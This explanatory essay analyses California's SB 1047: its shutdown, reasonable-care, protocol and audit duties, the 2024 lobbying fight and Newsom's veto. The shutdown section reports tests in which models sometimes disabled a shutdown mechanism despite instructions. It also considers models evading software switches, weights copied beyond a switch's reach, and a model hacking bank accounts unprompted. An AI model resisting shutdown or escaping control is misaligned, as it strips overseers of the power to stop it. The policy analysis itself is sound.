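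The bill's text was less clear than that when Li wrote. Until the late-August amendment, "controlled by a developer" applied to derivatives but not to the covered model itself, so Brookings hesitated to call Li's claim a misrepresentation. But even the looser wording called for models to stop operating, not for anyone to delete a researcher's files.

The amendment answered the objection to the shutdown switch but did little for critics who worried more about liability. Dean Ball, in Hyperdimensional's *SB 1047 is Amended*, still called the bill "a kind of purgatory for open models". Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, also thought that liability for what others did with a model would hurt open-source development, according to From the New World's *The Endgame of California's Anti-AI Bill*. The August amendments protected people who build on open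 models, but not the company that published the weights. As Calvin explained, anyone who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning had no duties as a developer.

That fear had a basis. Brookings noted that a determined person could strip the safeguards from the leading open models of 2024 in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. A jury might well have decided that a company releasing a dangerous model in that form had not taken reasonable care. Brookings added that ordinary negligence law might lead to the same result without the bill. Either way, the pressure on open-weight developers would have come from the duty of care. The shutdown duty was easier on a company that published its weights than on one that kept every copy on its own servers, because the legislature had exempted copies outside the developer's control.

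### Copied and uncooperative models

The exemption made it possible to comply with the duty, but it also removed much of the duty's value in the cases where a shutdown might matter most. Thezvi's guide to the bill described the exemption as a legal answer to a physical problem. If an open-weight model ever had to be shut down, nobody could do it, and the exemption would only mean that the developer was not at fault. The same goes for stolen weights, because anyone with one surviving copy can make as many more as there are chips to run them on.

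The switch still had uses. Suppose a gang is using Tamarack's hosted model to plan an attack on a water system. Tamarack can cut off the gang's accounts, and if the gang keeps opening new ones, Tamarack can turn off the model. The gang has no copy of its own to use instead. A shutdown would also work on a training run that had started to go wrong, if nobody had yet moved the weights elsewhere. The capability is therefore most useful early in a model's life, which is a good reason to require it before training instead of before release.

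A model might also interfere with its own shutdown. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous behavior in AI systems, reported in 2025 that in tests, several leading models sometimes disabled a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. In some cases they did so despite an explicit instruction to allow the shutdown.

How much this matters depends on where the switch is. A command sent through software that the model can edit is a poor safeguard against that model, but a technician can cut the power to a rack of servers regardless of what the model does. The Assembly committee had explained in June that developers could put the capability in hardware, and the cluster duty worked at that level from the start. However, the bill did not require hardware switches or, as the *Section-By-Section Summary* noted, prescribe any other method of shutdown.

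A developer that relied on a software switch would have been taking a legal risk, because the bill required developers to have the shutdown capability, not just to make a reasonable attempt at it. If tests showed that the model could block the command, the attorney general could have argued that the developer had no shutdown capability at all. But the bill did not explicitly require such a test. A hardware switch can also fail if the model, or a person working with it, sends a copy to a machine that the switch does not control before anyone notices the problem.

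## The duty of reasonable care and the safety protocol required before training

The shutdown duty required a developer to have the capability to shut down its model, regardless of how careful it had been. Most of SB 1047's other safety duties required reasonable care, the standard courts already apply to car crashes and injuries from broken stairs. The bill also required each developer to write a safety and security protocol before training a covered model, describing the care it would take. That protocol would have been the main evidence in any dispute over whether the developer had been careful enough.

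### Ordinary care under California law

California's general negligence statute, *Civil Code section 1714*, dates from 1872 and makes everyone responsible for injuries that result from their "want of ordinary care or skill". Someone who sues under it has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care, fell short of it and thereby caused an injury. *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (Choi, 2024) gives the example of a driver who runs a red light and hits nobody. The driver may get a ticket, but no one can sue for negligence because no one was injured.

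In *Rowland v. Christian*, the leading California case on the duty of care, Peters (1968) wrote for the California Supreme Court that everyone owes ordinary care unless a statute or a clear public policy creates an exception. In 1963 James Rowland, a guest in Nancy Christian's apartment, severed tendons in his hand when the cracked porcelain handle of a bathroom faucet broke as he turned off the water. By his account, she had known about the crack for two weeks and had not warned him. The court dropped the older rule that social guests had to take a home as they found it. Under the decision, a court considering an exception to the duty should weigh, among other things, how foreseeable the harm was, how closely the defendant's conduct was connected to it, and how heavy a burden the duty would impose.

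An AI developer in California therefore owes a duty of care unless it persuades a court to make an exception. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) took a similar view of American law in general. In one of their examples, a company's researchers ask a new model to write a computer worm to test its abilities, and the worm escapes from the test environment and damages machines around the world. They thought the company might well be liable under existing law, but found little if any case law on companies that develop general-purpose models.

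### The Hand formula, with and without a known probability

Ordinary care does not require every possible precaution. Driving at night is risky but not negligent, as the newsletter fathomai points out, while speeding at night on a winding residential road can be negligent. The best-known test for negligence comes from Learned Hand, a federal appeals judge, in a case about a barge carrying flour.

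In January 1944 a row of barges broke loose from a Manhattan pier after a tug's crew had adjusted their lines. One of them, the *Anna C*, drifted into a tanker, whose propeller broke a hole in her hull. Two nearby tugs with pumps could have kept her afloat, but nobody was on board to notice the leak. The bargee, who was supposed to look after her, had been away for 21 hours. Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, had to decide whether his absence meant the barge's owner had been careless. He wrote that this depended on the probability that the barge would break away (P), the gravity of the injury if she did (L, for loss) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). An owner is liable for omitting a precaution if B is less than P times L. Hand concluded that the owner should have had someone aboard during working hours, so it had to bear part of the loss.

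SB 1047 did not mention the formula, but the formula helps show what reasonable care might have required. Suppose Tamarack, the imaginary developer with the $300 million model, could delay release by two months so that outside biologists can test the model and engineers can fix any problems found. The delay and testing would cost $20 million, and a disaster would cost $10 billion. The testing would lower the chance that the model contributes to such a disaster from 1 in 200 to 1 in 1,000. That would reduce the expected loss by 0.004 × $10 billion, or $40 million, which is more than the $20 million cost, so it would be unreasonable to skip the testing. If the testing lowered the chance only to 1 in 250, it would save an expected $10 million, and Tamarack could reasonably skip it.

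This calculation uses the reduction in the probability of an accident, whereas Hand used the probability itself. The difference hardly mattered in his case, because a bargee on board would very likely have saved the barge.

The calculation is possible only because the probabilities are invented. Barges break loose often enough for people in a harbor to roughly estimate the odds, but in July 2024 Anthropic described AI catastrophes as "still hypothetical". Suppose one expert thinks the testing would remove a 1 in 100 chance of disaster and another thinks it would remove a 1 in 100,000 chance. The expected saving is $100 million by the first estimate and $100,000 by the second. The testing is worth its cost if the true figure is above 1 in 500, but Tamarack has no data that would show whether it is. Laboratory tests can reveal what a model can do, but not how many people will try to misuse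 it or how many will succeed.

The size of the loss is also uncertain. If the disaster might cost $1 trillion, the break-even chance drops to 1 in 50,000, so a probability no one can check could make even a very expensive precaution seem obligatory. Developers can also underestimate the risk. As van der Merwe and colleagues pointed out, under a pure liability system the companies most eager to release a model are the ones that judge it safest, even if that judgment is irrational. After a disaster, a jury would be tempted to overestimate how likely it had been, since it is hard to believe that something that just happened ever looked unlikely.

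SB 1047 partly avoided this problem rather than solving it. It directed courts to consider how well a developer had investigated and managed the risk, which is much easier to establish than the risk itself.

### Where the bill used the standard

The California Legislature's final text used the word "reasonable" in several different ways, and a few duties had no such qualifier.

| Duty | Standard |
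|---|---|
| Cybersecurity, before training | "Reasonable" protections suited to the risks |
| Shutdown capability, before training | No qualifier |
| Protocol, before training | Protections that would satisfy the duty of reasonable care if they worked |
| Testing procedure in the protocol | Reasonable care to find out whether the model poses an unreasonable risk |
| Other appropriate measures, before training | Reasonable care |
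| Assessment of the finished model, before use or release | No qualifier |
| Safeguards, before use or release | Reasonable care |
| Tracing actions and harms to the model, before use or release | Reasonable care, as far as reasonably possible |
| Use or release | Prohibited if there is an unreasonable risk of critical harm |

The bill's duty to make harms traceable, which it called attribution, addressed a weakness in ordinary negligence law, which requires victims to prove what caused their injury. Van der Merwe and colleagues gave the example of a woman whose bank login a criminal steals with the help of an AI system. She may never learn that AI was involved, let alone who developed it. A developer might have met the attribution duty by keeping logs or by marking the model's output so that investigators could recognize it. This would have been harder with open weights, since users can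 remove such marks and the developer has no logs of their activity.

SB 1047 required the protocol to satisfy "the developer's duty to take reasonable care to avoid producing" a model that posed an unreasonable risk, but no separate clause created a duty in those words. The closest match was the duty to take reasonable care over "other appropriate measures". A court would probably have treated the two as the same duty, because otherwise the protocol would have had to satisfy a duty that did not exist.

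The release ban applied even if a developer had taken reasonable care. If Tamarack had done everything a sensible company would do and still ended up with a model that could guide an amateur through making a nerve agent, it could not have sold the model until it had reduced the risk. A developer in this position should stop until it has fixed the problem, according to thezvi.

### The four factors

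In deciding whether a developer had exercised reasonable care, a court would have considered the quality of its safety protocol and how faithfully it had followed it. The court would also have compared the protocol and its implementation with those of "developers of comparably powerful models", and considered how well and how rigorously the developer had investigated, documented, evaluated and managed the risks of critical harm. The bill called these considerations "relevant but not conclusive".

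Three of the four listed factors concerned the protocol. Ignoring a careful plan would have counted against a company, and so would faithfully following a poor one. The list did not include the cost of precautions, which is one side of Hand's formula. But the list was not exhaustive, and courts consider cost when judging reasonable care, so a developer could still have argued that a safeguard was too expensive for the good it would do.

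SB 1047's emphasis on investigation would have corrected a bad incentive in negligence law. A company that looks hard for dangers creates records that a victim's lawyer can later use to argue that the company knew about them. Van der Merwe and colleagues warned that fear of this could discourage developers from looking, and suggested that legislatures require the investigation or let it count in the developer's favor. SB 1047 would have done both. A developer would have had to assess whether its model was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm, record its tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and keep the records for five years after the model went out of use. Doing this well would have helped the developer in court under the fourth factor.

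### What the protocol had to contain

Three leading developers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had already published policies of this kind, describing how they would test new models for catastrophic dangers and what they would do if they found any. Anthropic reported that it had applied its own policy to two major product launches and found the burden reasonable for a company able to train a covered model. But the policies were voluntary, so a company could drop or ignore its own.

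Under SB 1047, the protocol had to set out the protections and procedures the developer would use to meet its duty of care. It had to state its requirements objectively and in enough detail that an outsider could readily tell whether the developer had followed them. For example, a promise that two named executives would review the results of a biological weapons test before the model's release would have met this standard, while a promise to "take safety seriously at every stage" would have been too vague.

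The protocol also had to identify a testing procedure that addressed two problems. The first was modification after training. Someone might fine-tune the model, connect it to new tools or remove its safeguards, so testing only the version that customers see would not have been enough. The second was that people might use the model to modify models or create another covered model in a way that could lead to critical harm. A model that can do AI research might be harmless in conversation and still help someone build a dangerous new model.

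The developer also had to describe in detail how it would meet its obligations and implement its safeguards, when it would carry out a full shutdown, and how it could change the protocol. The protocol had to prohibit anyone from training, operating or possessing the developer's covered models, or giving outsiders access to them, without complying with it. The developer had to make senior staff responsible for compliance and review the protocol every year in light of the model's changing capabilities and industry best practices.

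The public would have seen a redacted copy of the safety protocol. A developer could have removed material only where reasonably necessary to protect public safety, trade secrets or legally confidential information. This rule left some room for abuse, because nearly any detail of how a company trains and tests its models might count as a trade secret. The attorney general could have requested the full version and checked the redactions, but outsiders could not have obtained it through a public records request.

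### Audits and signed statements

Outside auditors would have checked each developer every year, with access to unredacted material. Their signed report would have covered the steps the developer had taken to comply, any failures they had found, and the developer's internal controls, including whether the people responsible for safety had any real power. The developer would have had to publish a redacted copy of this report too. An auditor who intentionally or recklessly broke the rules would have faced a penalty of up to $50,000 for a first violation.

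Within 30 days of first using or releasing a covered model, and every year while it remained in use, the developer also had to send the attorney general a statement of compliance signed by its chief technology officer or someone more senior. The statement had to cover which critical harms the model might reasonably cause and how large they might be, the risk that the protocol would not be enough to prevent them, and how the officer had checked that the company was complying.

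An executive would have had to sign an assessment of how the protocol might fail, whereas a company's published safety plan naturally describes what the plan achieves. A frank assessment would have given the attorney general useful information. The statement would have looked very bad in a later lawsuit if the executive had dismissed a danger that the company's own engineers had raised. The bill did not require the developer to publish the statement.

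Critics worried about the cost of these requirements. The guide by thezvi cited a thinly traded prediction market that gave an 81 percent chance that an audit would be available for under $500,000. That amount is half a percent of the computing cost of a $100 million training run. The estimate is weak evidence because nobody had yet carried out such an audit, but companies of this size could have afforded ten times as much. Anthropic was more concerned about the quality of audits. It thought a well-run system could give auditors clear standards, but a badly run one might distract them from the core safety questions.

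### Planning for a model that does not exist

Developers had to have the protocol in place before they began training. Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, also saw a catch-22 in this requirement, complaining in *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* that developers would have to certify a model's safety "before they have even begun testing the model".

This complaint was about an early draft that still had the exemption. The final bill required the developer to set up its governance program before training and assess the model's risks afterward, much as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had described in June, so no one had to certify an untrained model.

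In July, Anthropic made the narrower objection that training can last several months, and a developer cannot realistically describe in advance every test it will run at the end in enough detail for others to repeat. The August amendments largely resolved this. The final text required a testing procedure before training, but the developer had to record the specific tests and results only before it used or released the model, "as and when reasonably possible". The developer could also run tests without first completing the steps required for release, which removed a possible problem that Anthropic had noticed in an earlier draft.

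There were good reasons to require a safety protocol before training. Thieves can steal a model's weights during training. A model can also cause damage in the laboratory, like the escaped worm in the example by van der Merwe and colleagues. And it is easier for a company to decide honestly what test result would stop it from selling a model before it has spent $100 million on the model and promised it to customers.

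If a model had an ability that no one had foreseen, a protocol written a year earlier might still not cover it. The developer could amend the protocol, and its duty to take reasonable care would probably have required it to. But the developer could also amend the protocol to relax a limit that the new model had just failed to meet. Apart from the duty to publish the change, the main check on this was that a court could ask whether a reasonable developer would have made it.

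### Peers, custom and costly oversight

SB 1047 did not name a method for alignment training or oversight. Alignment training is meant to make a model behave as its developer intends, including when nobody is watching. Oversight means checking what the model does once it is running. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* says developers were "free to determine how they will implement" their protocols.

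The duty of care would have covered both subjects anyway. The critical harms included crimes by a model under limited human oversight. In another example from van der Merwe and colleagues, a user tells a model to make money, and the model hacks into bank accounts, although neither the user nor the developer meant it to. A developer that had done nothing to train its model against such behavior, or to catch it, would have struggled to show that it had taken reasonable care.

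It is less clear how much Tamarack had to do. Suppose it could have a second AI system check every action its model takes on customers' computers and block suspicious ones. This would add 15 percent to running costs and annoy customers by slowing the model down. Hand's formula can't firmly settle whether Tamarack had to do this, because no one knows how likely a disaster is without the monitor. A court would therefore have relied heavily on what other developers do. If most of them ran such a monitor, Tamarack would have needed a very good reason not to. If none did, Tamarack would have argued that its protocol and practices were comparable to its competitors'.

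An older opinion by the same judge explains why that might not have been enough. In March 1928, two tugs, the *Montrose* and the *T.J. Hooper*, were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale came up off New Jersey, and two of the barges sank. The government weather bureau had broadcast warnings by radio twice a day. Four other tows had taken shelter at an anchorage because their masters were influenced partly by the morning forecast and partly by one another. The two tugs sailed on because their masters' personal radio sets were not working. Only one company on that coast supplied its tugs with radios.

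The tugs' owner was therefore following the usual practice, but Hand (1932) still held it liable in *The T.J. Hooper*. He wrote that common practice is usually a good guide to prudence, but "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, so the courts must finally decide what prudence requires. A good radio was cheap and reasonably reliable, and crews could use it to get warnings they could not get any other way. Since some owners had thought radios necessary, he was willing to say that they were right "and the others too slack".

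SB 1047's factors fit this rule well because the comparison with peers was relevant but not conclusive. If an AI safeguard was cheap, proven and available, a developer could not have excused its absence by showing that competitors lacked it too. One competitor's adoption of it might have been enough to show that the rest were lax. This partly answers a worry that thezvi recorded among supporters of a tougher bill, that reasonable care means little if the whole industry's habits are reckless.

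The case is much less useful for safeguards that are expensive or unproven, as many important ones are, because a radio in 1928 was a finished product. According to Choi, a reasonable AI developer must know the techniques in common use but would not be legally required to adopt cutting-edge research that is not yet well established in practice. A promising new alignment method would therefore have stayed optional until it had spread, and competitive pressure may keep an expensive method from spreading. The comparison with peers is weakest for the company furthest ahead, which has few or no developers of "comparably powerful models" to learn from, even though its model is the most likely to be dangerous in a new way.

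The release ban would have mattered most if the best available alignment training still left a model with an unreasonable risk of causing a catastrophe. The developer could not have released the model, even if nobody knew how to do better.

### What the bill added to ordinary negligence law

Anthropic and the bill's sponsors both described SB 1047 as clarifying existing law. That is accurate for the standard itself, since developers already owed reasonable care. The bill would have changed who could enforce that duty, when, and with what evidence.

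Ordinarily, victims of negligence must sue for themselves, after the harm. SB 1047 would have let the attorney general sue too, and seek a court order requiring a developer to correct a danger before anyone was hurt. Victims would have kept their own right to sue, and could have drawn on the developer's published protocol and audit report, where otherwise they might have spent years trying to obtain internal documents. Breaking the bill's rules would also have weakened a developer's position in those suits, because courts often treat the violation of a safety statute as powerful evidence of carelessness.

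The bill would also have barred developers from using their terms of service to shift liability under the bill to customers. If a group of companies had structured itself to unreasonably avoid liability, leaving a subsidiary with few assets to face the state's lawsuit, a court could have held the affiliated companies liable together.

The bill capped monetary penalties for harm or an imminent threat at a share of the cost of the computing power used in training, based on average market prices for cloud computing. Salaries, data and any discount the developer had negotiated did not affect the calculation. Suppose a court found that the developer of a $100 million model had broken its own protocol and then released the model when it posed an unreasonable risk. If the court treated these as a first and a second violation, the penalties could have reached 10 percent for the first and 30 percent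 for the second, or $40 million in total. The bill did not explain how to count violations that arose from the same event.

These sums are small compared with the harms in question. The maximum first penalty for a $100 million model was $10 million, or 2 percent of the smallest critical harm measured in money, which was $500 million. The attorney general could also seek damages, which had no cap and were the larger threat. A developer found responsible for a $2 billion cyberattack might have owed $10 million in penalties and $2 billion in damages, plus punitive damages in a bad enough case. Most of that liability existed without the bill. Van der Merwe and colleagues concluded that lawsuits could supplement safety regulation but not replace it. They noted that, regardless of what a company can afford to pay, judges sometimes reduce liability for very large harms because they consider "enormous"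 liability unfair.

The penalties could have applied to harms far short of a catastrophe. The clause covered any violation that caused bodily harm, property damage or theft, with no minimum level of harm. Read literally, it might have allowed the state to fine a developer that failed to carry out a security measure in its protocol if a thief then stole the model's weights.

### Whether "reasonable" was too vague

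Developers wanted to know in advance whether they were complying, but they could not determine this from the word "reasonable." In reply, thezvi argued that the alternatives are worse. A legislature could write a checklist of required tests, which would soon be out of date, or have a government body approve each model. It could also impose strict liability, under which a developer pays for any harm no matter how careful it was. American courts have applied reasonable care to nearly every kind of activity for well over a century, and ladder makers and hospitals are able to operate under it.

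That reply is good but incomplete. Reasonable care works well for driving because jurors drive and people broadly agree on how a careful driver behaves. Choi argued that the standard works less well where experts are deeply divided, as they are over ordinary software. Decades of attempts to define "reasonable" software development have produced rival schools and little evidence that one is safer than another. For AI, he noted, even the federal government acknowledged in its own guidance on managing risk that there was a lack of consensus on how to measure it. But only a few companies build the most capable models, and they use similar methods, so they may agree on standard practice sooner than programmers did.

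Choi suggested that the law treat AI developers more like doctors. A doctor generally meets the standard of care by following an established practice of the profession, even if only a minority of the profession accepts it. This would have given developers more certainty but lost much of what *The T.J. Hooper* offers, because a profession that sets its own standard can lag far behind as long as its practices aren't obviously unacceptable. That seems a lot to give up for an industry whose members had been writing safety policies for only about a year.

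The final bill reduced the vagueness but did not remove it. It included the four factors and required developers to consider industry best practices and guidance from bodies such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency that writes technical standards. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection observed that the required risk assessments broadly matched what developers already claimed to do. Before any harm occurred, a company that wrote a serious protocol and followed it would have faced little risk from the vagueness of "reasonable", since the worst outcome was normally a court order to change its practices. The objection was stronger for liability after a catastrophe, but the developer would have faced the same vague word under Civil Code section 1714.

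### Liability for other people's misuse

CalChamber argued that liability should rest with the user who intends harm instead of "automatically defaulting to the developer", who cannot foresee or block every use of a model. Most people share this intuition and would not blame the publisher of a chemistry textbook if a reader used it to poison someone.

Under negligence law, a person usually has no duty to stop strangers from harming one another, but Choi noted an exception for someone who has actively increased the danger. Courts now tend to excuse a defendant if the misuse was unforeseeable, according to van der Merwe and colleagues. AI developers would find that hard to argue, since many of them have publicly warned about such misuse. But some courts have protected gun manufacturers from liability even for foreseeable shootings, because they thought such suits would be bad for society. California's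 legislature took a different view, stating in section 1714 that the design, distribution and marketing of firearms are "not exempt" from the duty of ordinary care.

Liability under the final bill was also far from automatic. Suppose a gang uses Tamarack's model to plan an attack on a power grid that causes $800 million in damage. To hold Tamarack responsible for a critical harm, the attorney general would have had to get past several obstacles:

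- If the gang could reasonably have found the same instructions elsewhere, such as in a library book, the harm did not count.
- If the gang had combined the model with other software, the model must have materially contributed to what that software could do.
- Tamarack's own creation, storage, use or release of the model must have caused or materially enabled the harm. The *Section-By-Section Summary* expected judges to ask whether the gang could have done it anyway.
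- Tamarack must have broken one of the bill's duties, for example by failing to take reasonable care over its safeguards.

The gang would also have remained liable. CalChamber was writing about an earlier draft, but even that draft did not make a developer liable merely because someone had misused its model.

A related defense is that the model, not the developer, caused the harm. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis of a later bill on defenses in AI lawsuits, warned that courts may struggle with foreseeability when a system behaves in ways its developer could not predict. Choi considered this defense weak, because a company that releases a volatile system without proper controls has been careless even if it could not predict exactly what would go wrong. Ramakrishnan, a Yale law professor, goes further and argues that if a model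 does something closely resembling an intentional wrong or a crime, victims should be able to take their case to a jury without further evidence of what the developer did wrong. SB 1047 had no such rule, and the attorney general would still have had to prove a violation.

Supporters also cited existing law in the bill's defense. If failing to take reasonable care was already illegal, thezvi asked, how could a bill requiring it threaten any business that didn't depend on carelessness? The argument has some merit, but it overlooks enforcement. Even under the same standard of care, SB 1047 would have made a successful lawsuit against a developer more likely by adding a public enforcer and creating written records. A careful company could still object to that, since juries make mistakes and trials are expensive even for the winner.

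Developers would have had their best defense when someone else had retrained the model. Choi considered it easier to call a harm unforeseeable when the altered model behaves quite differently from the original. The protocol would have weakened that defense as well, because a developer that had described in detail how it tested for the effects of later modifications could hardly have told a court that it never expected any.

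## The campaign against the bill and the governor's veto, August and September 2024

As SB 1047 neared its final votes in August 2024, technology companies, investors and members of Congress argued that California should not pass any such law. Several wrote to Newsom asking for a veto. He vetoed the bill on September 29, but the main reason he gave hardly appears in their letters.

### The two sides

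OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill in a letter to Wiener on August 21. The company supported developing frontier models safely but thought that only the federal government should regulate them. Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). He was nearly right, because although OpenAI objected to giving the attorney general and a state board power over weapons risks, its complaint was that a state would hold that power.

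Meta told Wiener that the bill threatened to make California unfavorable to AI development, and Google also sent a letter of concern, according to a Reuters report in ThePrint. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) predicted that the bill would reduce innovation and investment and weaken the United States' position. A coalition's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom*, published by the technology trade association NetChoice (2024), argued that no amendment could fix the bill because it regulated the development of models instead of their misuse. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the research team Google Brain, took much the same view. Fei-Fei Li's narrower objection concerned people who build on open-weight models.

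Some of the campaign's claims were inaccurate. Dozens of startup founders signed a letter, organized by the incubator Y Combinator, claiming that developers could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse. Lovely called this flatly untrue in *Lies and deception*. The claim probably came from earlier drafts of the bill, which required developers to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury. But perjury requires a deliberate lie, and the August amendments removed the perjury penalty.

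On August 15, eight Democratic members of Congress from California asked Newsom to veto the bill if it reached him. Three of them, Ro Khanna, Anna Eshoo and Zoe Lofgren, represented parts of Silicon Valley, and the others were Nanette Barragán, Ami Bera, Tony Cárdenas, Lou Correa and Scott Peters. According to Government Technology's *Members of U.S. Congress Urge Veto of California AI Bill*, they acknowledged that they rarely commented on state legislation, but thought the bill posed needless risk to the state's economy with "very little public safety benefit". They also thought it unreasonable to expect developers to control everything users do, as Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024) reported. Khanna said in a separate statement that the bill would punish individual entrepreneurs and small businesses, according to Opportunity Now's *Silicon Valley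 Reps*, which reprinted it.

Nancy Pelosi, the former speaker of the House, then came out against the bill too. Lovely pointed out that Pelosi cited Li and the eight members to support her position, and that OpenAI's letter cited Pelosi and the members. Part of the opposition's apparent weight therefore came from opponents citing one another.

The best-known supporters were Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. On August 7, they wrote to state leaders with the law professor Lawrence Lessig and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. In *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024), the four called the bill "the bare minimum for effective regulation" and noted that companies would not need a license or anyone's permission to train a model, and would assess their own risks. Elon Musk, whose company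 xAI was building frontier models and would probably have been covered by the bill, wrote that California "should probably pass" it, according to a news report on iSideWith.

Three advocacy groups sponsored the bill: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice, a youth organization. In *Setting the Record Straight*, Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice answered the members of Congress point by point and cited a poll in which 77 percent of likely California voters supported the bill. Few voters are likely to have known its details, so such a figure depends heavily on how the pollster described the bill.

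Anthropic wrote to Newsom on August 21 that the amended bill's benefits likely outweighed its costs, but did not ask him to sign it. It blamed some of the opposition on the bill's supporters, who it thought had realized very late how much burdensome or illogical rules could harm their cause. It also warned that a law requiring only transparency might let companies publish very weak safety plans and face nothing worse than public disapproval. It wanted a further incentive, such as stronger liability for catastrophes.

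By then the bill had passed four policy committees by wide margins, according to Wiener. The Assembly passed the final text on August 28 and the Senate agreed to it the next day, which left the decision to Newsom.

### Innovation and companies leaving the state

In an August 7 letter to Wiener, Lofgren argued that the bill would hurt small companies even if they did not have to comply with it (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). A startup that cannot spend $100 million on training a model can still download one that Meta has trained. If Meta kept its next model private for fear of liability, the startup could not use it.

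Andreessen Horowitz also warned of regulatory capture, in which large companies bend the rules to suit themselves. Its *SB 1047 What You Need to Know With Anjney Midha* predicted that companies with large legal teams would shape the bill's definitions while startups and academics lost out. Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) raised a similar worry in an August 19 letter to the Assembly's speaker, arguing that a law covering only a few major firms invites those firms to influence the regulator.

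Wiener's reply to Lofgren, *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024), relied on the $100 million threshold, which excluded nearly every developer. The largest companies had also already promised, to the White House and at a summit in Seoul, to do much of the testing the bill required. Anthropic, which would have had to comply, said the amendments had greatly reduced its concerns about innovation.

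This deals well with the direct cost of the bill but not with the startup in Fresno. The startup's loss would have depended on how companies such as Meta reacted to the duty of care, which nobody could measure in advance. The capture argument looks weaker, because OpenAI, Google and Meta all complained about the bill that was supposed to favor the largest developers.

Lofgren also warned that companies might incorporate elsewhere or decline to release their models in California. She gave the example of Meta, which had recently withheld some advanced models from Europe because of the rules there. OpenAI predicted that engineers would leave the state.

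Supporters replied that companies would gain nothing by moving, because the duties applied to any developer doing business in California, wherever it was based. Bengio and colleagues thought it absurd to expect large companies to abandon the world's fifth-largest economy over safety tests. Wiener recalled that people had also predicted an exodus over the state's data privacy law, and it had not happened.

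The bill has no clause on out-of-state developers, so its reach would have depended on the general limits of state jurisdiction. A company selling a model to millions of Californians could hardly have escaped it by moving to another state. The threat to withhold models from California was more credible, since Meta had kept a product out of Europe, a very large market, while continuing to do business there.

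Lofgren and Eshoo also noted that a developer could publish a model's weights in another state and Californians could download them. This would have been a gap in the bill if the developer did no business in California. Large California companies would have had to give up their California customers to benefit from the gap, so it gave them no reason to leave.

### Federal or state law

OpenAI based its case for federal regulation on the harms the bill listed. Judging whether a model could help someone make a nerve agent requires experts on nerve agents, and there are few of them. OpenAI argued that if the states competed with Washington to hire them, the expertise would be spread too thinly. It also argued that different state rules would burden developers and that only the federal government can negotiate with other countries.

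Lofgren and Eshoo had some authority on this point because they had defended California's privacy and clean-air laws when others in Congress wanted federal law to override them. But on frontier AI, they thought the national interest was strong enough that the state should defer to the federal government.

Supporters mostly agreed that a good federal law would be better, but they disagreed with opponents about what to do until there was one. Wiener wrote that apart from banning TikTok, Congress had passed no major technology legislation since computers used floppy disks. Gandhi told the members that if they disliked a state law, they could write a federal one to override it. Anthropic also thought national security risks might in theory belong with the federal government, but doubted that Congress would act in time.

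The bill did not apply where federal law preempted it, and it required the state's safety guidance to be consistent with guidance from the U.S. AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. These provisions weaken the complaint in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024) that the bill would duplicate federal efforts.

The federal efforts were also thin. OpenAI listed three bills in Congress that it supported. It described the first as backing the new AI Safety Institute, the second as widening access to research resources and the third as concerning education, but did not describe any of them as giving developers a safety duty. The strongest federal measure was an executive order by President Biden. It required companies to share safety test results with the government for models that posed serious risks, a group of industry associations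 told a state Senate committee that spring, according to the committee's staff analysis of SB 1047. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, whereas a state statute would have remained in force after the change of president.

### Evidence of catastrophic risk

Lofgren thought the science of AI safety was in its infancy. Developers had no standardized test that could reliably show whether a model might cause a critical harm. She saw little scientific evidence that advanced models led to mass casualties, though there was plenty of evidence of discrimination and misinformation. If nobody can measure a risk, a law against unreasonable risk leaves companies guessing how to comply, and they may spend their safety budgets on the wrong problem. Lofgren and Eshoo preferred federal controls on the physical tools needed to make weapons.

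Wiener cited Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who expected that models would soon be able to create new pathogens. He pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic had named biological weapons as a potential threat from their own models. The Senate committee's analysis quoted METR, a nonprofit that had tested models for both companies. METR thought it was no longer obvious that systems more capable than GPT-4 would be unable to cause catastrophic harm.

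These were mostly informed people's judgments rather than measurements, so Lofgren had a point. Anthropic expected serious misuse to become possible in as little as one to three years. It knew more about its models than any legislator did, but an AI company also has some interest in people thinking its technology is powerful.

Bengio and colleagues replied that if the risks were only science fiction, companies should not mind being accountable for them. This is a poor argument, since developers would have had to pay auditors and lawyers whether or not the risks were real. A better argument is that the evidence Lofgren wanted could hardly exist before a disaster unless someone looked for it, and the bill would have required developers to look. Controls on laboratory equipment would not have conflicted with this requirement, and they would not address an attack on a power grid.

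Lofgren got one detail wrong when she wrote that the bill made companies adhere to federal guidance that did not yet exist. The final text required them only to "consider" such guidance, and the federal institute had published a detailed draft in July. As for discrimination and deepfakes, Wiener listed nine other bills on such subjects then before the legislature, which normally takes up problems one bill at a time.

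### What the veto message left out

In his message to the Senate, Newsom (2024) rejected two of the opponents' main arguments, that there was no problem to solve and that California had no role in regulating risks to national security. He wrote that a "California-only approach may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act. Lofgren still welcomed the veto the same day. In House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024), she repeated her view, which Newsom had declined to accept, that the federal government should handle the issue.

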